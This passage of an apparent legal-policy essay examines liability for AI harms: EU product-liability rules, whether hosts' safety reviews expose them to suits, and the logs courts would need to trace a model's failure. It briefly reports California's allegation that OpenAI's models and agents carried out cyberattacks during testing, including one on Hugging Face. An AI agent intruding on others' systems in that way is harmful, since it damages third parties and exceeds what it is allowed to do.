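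The result changes if the pharmacy stored an outdated leaflet. The model and the serving software would then have worked properly, and Amazon and OpenAI could argue that the fault lay in the pharmacy's product. The pharmacy might argue that no product was defective, because the directive doesn't treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled under the old directive that a newspaper wasn't a defective product even though its health advice wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes.

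The pharmacy's argument should fail if a court considers the software's purpose. A newspaper only prints a columnist's advice, but the assistant composes an answer to one patient's question, and people can reasonably expect software sold for that purpose to do it safely. But the directive doesn't define the line between wrong information and defective software, so courts will have to draw it.

Suppose a customer of a bank in the EU asks the bank's assistant what it costs to withdraw cash abroad, and the assistant says 1.5% when the fee is 2%. He withdraws €1,000 and pays €20 instead of the €15 he expected. He has lost €5 but suffered no injury, property damage or data corruption. The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, however large, so he would need a claim under contract or consumer law, normally against the bank.

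A host's liability under the directive depends mostly on what it supplies. Microsoft puts its own name on Copilot, so it would count as the manufacturer even though OpenAI made the model. A host that only distributes someone else's software is liable in limited cases, such as when the claimant can't identify a responsible company in the EU and the host doesn't name one or its own supplier within a month of being asked. Microsoft probably wouldn't be liable under the directive merely for approving GPT-4o, because a vote on a safety board doesn't make anyone a manufacturer.

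The directive also helps claimants who can't inspect the technology. If the patient presents a plausible case, a court can order the pharmacy or Amazon to disclose relevant evidence, and the court must presume a defect if the company refuses. A court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise.

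### Whether safety reviews create liability

Under American negligence law, a host that reviews a model may create evidence against itself. The Adams estate's case against Microsoft depends heavily on the claim that Microsoft took part in the approval and knew about the shortened tests. If Microsoft had left the approval entirely to OpenAI, the estate would have much less to allege.

Monitoring after release creates the same problem. In the Tumbler Ridge suits, the families allege that OpenAI's automated system flagged the gunman's account in June 2025, eight months before he killed eight people, and that a safety team urged OpenAI's leaders to tell the police, but the leaders only closed the account. OpenAI has acknowledged that it didn't alert the police. A company that didn't monitor users' conversations could more easily argue, as OpenAI does in the Florida case, that it couldn't have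 known.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has a dangerous defect, and that the defect would lead to $100 million in damages. A host's review would catch half of such defects. The host's expected liability then depends on how often courts would hold it responsible for the defects that reach the public. The percentages here are invented:

| Legal rule | Host stays out | Host reviews the model |
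|---|---|---|
| Courts blame 5% of hosts that stay out and 40% of hosts that review | $0.1 million | $0.4 million |
| Hosts that review have complete immunity, and courts blame 5% of the others | $0.1 million | $0 |
| Courts blame 40% of hosts that unreasonably stay out and 10% of hosts that review carefully | $0.8 million | $0.1 million |

In the first row, reviewing the model halves the danger to the public but quadruples the host's expected liability, not counting the cost of the review. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the host against reviewing it. Immunity removes that problem, but it protects a host that does a superficial review as much as one that does a good review. The last rule gives the host a reason to review the model and to do it well.

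The main argument for protecting companies that test is that safety reviews need candour. An engineer who writes "this model may encourage psychosis" is doing what a reviewer should, but a claimant's lawyer may later read the sentence to a jury. If companies respond by keeping doubts out of writing or leaving review boards, the next dangerous model is more likely to be released. A host that reviews another company's model also has less control over it than the developer does, so it may seem unfair to hold the host to the same standard.

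The argument against protection is that liability gives companies a reason to act on what they find. A company with full immunity could discover a serious fault and release the model anyway, without having to compensate the people it injured. Good records can also help a defendant. If Microsoft's files show that it asked for more tests of GPT-4o and OpenAI refused, they would weaken the estate's claim against Microsoft. Ignorance doesn't always protect a company, either. Rinkerman notes that American juries have awarded punitive damages against companies that knew of an increased risk and didn't study it properly.

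Some proposals would protect developers more broadly. OpenAI has backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit frontier developers' liability for "critical harms" (Hoodline, 2026). If the law limited only developers' liability, plaintiffs could prefer to sue the host, even if it had less control over the model.

A narrower protection would be better. American law protects certain reports that hospitals prepare to learn from mistakes, but patients can still obtain their ordinary medical records. It also usually prevents claimants from using a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, so that companies don't hesitate to make repairs. For AI, the law could similarly protect reviewers' opinions and good-faith reports between companies. It shouldn't protect test results or a decision to release a model despite a known danger.

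Protection also shouldn't cover harm that a test itself causes. A company that breaks into someone else's computers during a safety test should pay for the damage like any other intruder. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI after several alleged cyberattacks involving its models and agents, including one in July on Hugging Face, which hosts a library of models. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

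### Records that would let a court trace a failure

To find out why the pharmacy's assistant gave the wrong limit, a court would need to compare what each company sent and received. If the pharmacy's request contained the last page of the leaflet but the text that reached the model didn't, Amazon's software lost it. If the page reached the model but the answer didn't reflect it, the error probably came from the model. If the page was missing from the request, the court should look at the pharmacy's documents and how its system searches them.

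The companies would therefore have to keep the full request, the retrieved passages, the text after the host processed it, the filters' decisions and the final answer. They would also need to record which versions of the model, serving software and settings produced that answer.

An expert could then repeat the request. Suppose the developer's copy gives a wrong answer in 10 of 200 tries, and the host's copy in 120 of 200. If the two copies differ only in the host's fault, and the fault never corrects an error, about 110 of the 120 wrong answers, or 92%, wouldn't have occurred without it. That is well above the "more likely than not" standard that American courts use in most civil cases. A court can identify the faulty part even though the expert couldn't explain why the model chose each word. As National Law Review notes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2025 that developers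 can't precisely explain such choices.

Normal storage periods are too short for this. The Adams estate sued about 130 days after her death, so a host that deletes logs after 30 days would no longer have had them. But keeping every conversation for years would expose a lot of private information. A reasonable compromise is for the product maker to keep encrypted copies for a limited time, and for every company to preserve its own records as soon as it learns of a serious injury.

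A joint review's written record should include the tests the reviewers planned and completed, how long testing took, any objections, and who approved the release. Each company should keep its own copy, so that neither can change the record alone. For GPT-4o, such a record could show whether OpenAI cut months of testing to one week, whether Microsoft knew, and whether Microsoft could have stopped the launch.

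Blycha and colleagues would go further and register AI agents and the people or companies legally responsible for them. They argue that existing technical systems can show that an agent had permission to act, but not who answers for what it did. A register could help when agents from several companies make deals with one another. It would add little in the case of the pharmacy's assistant, because the companies involved are already known and the hard part is proving which of them made the mistake.
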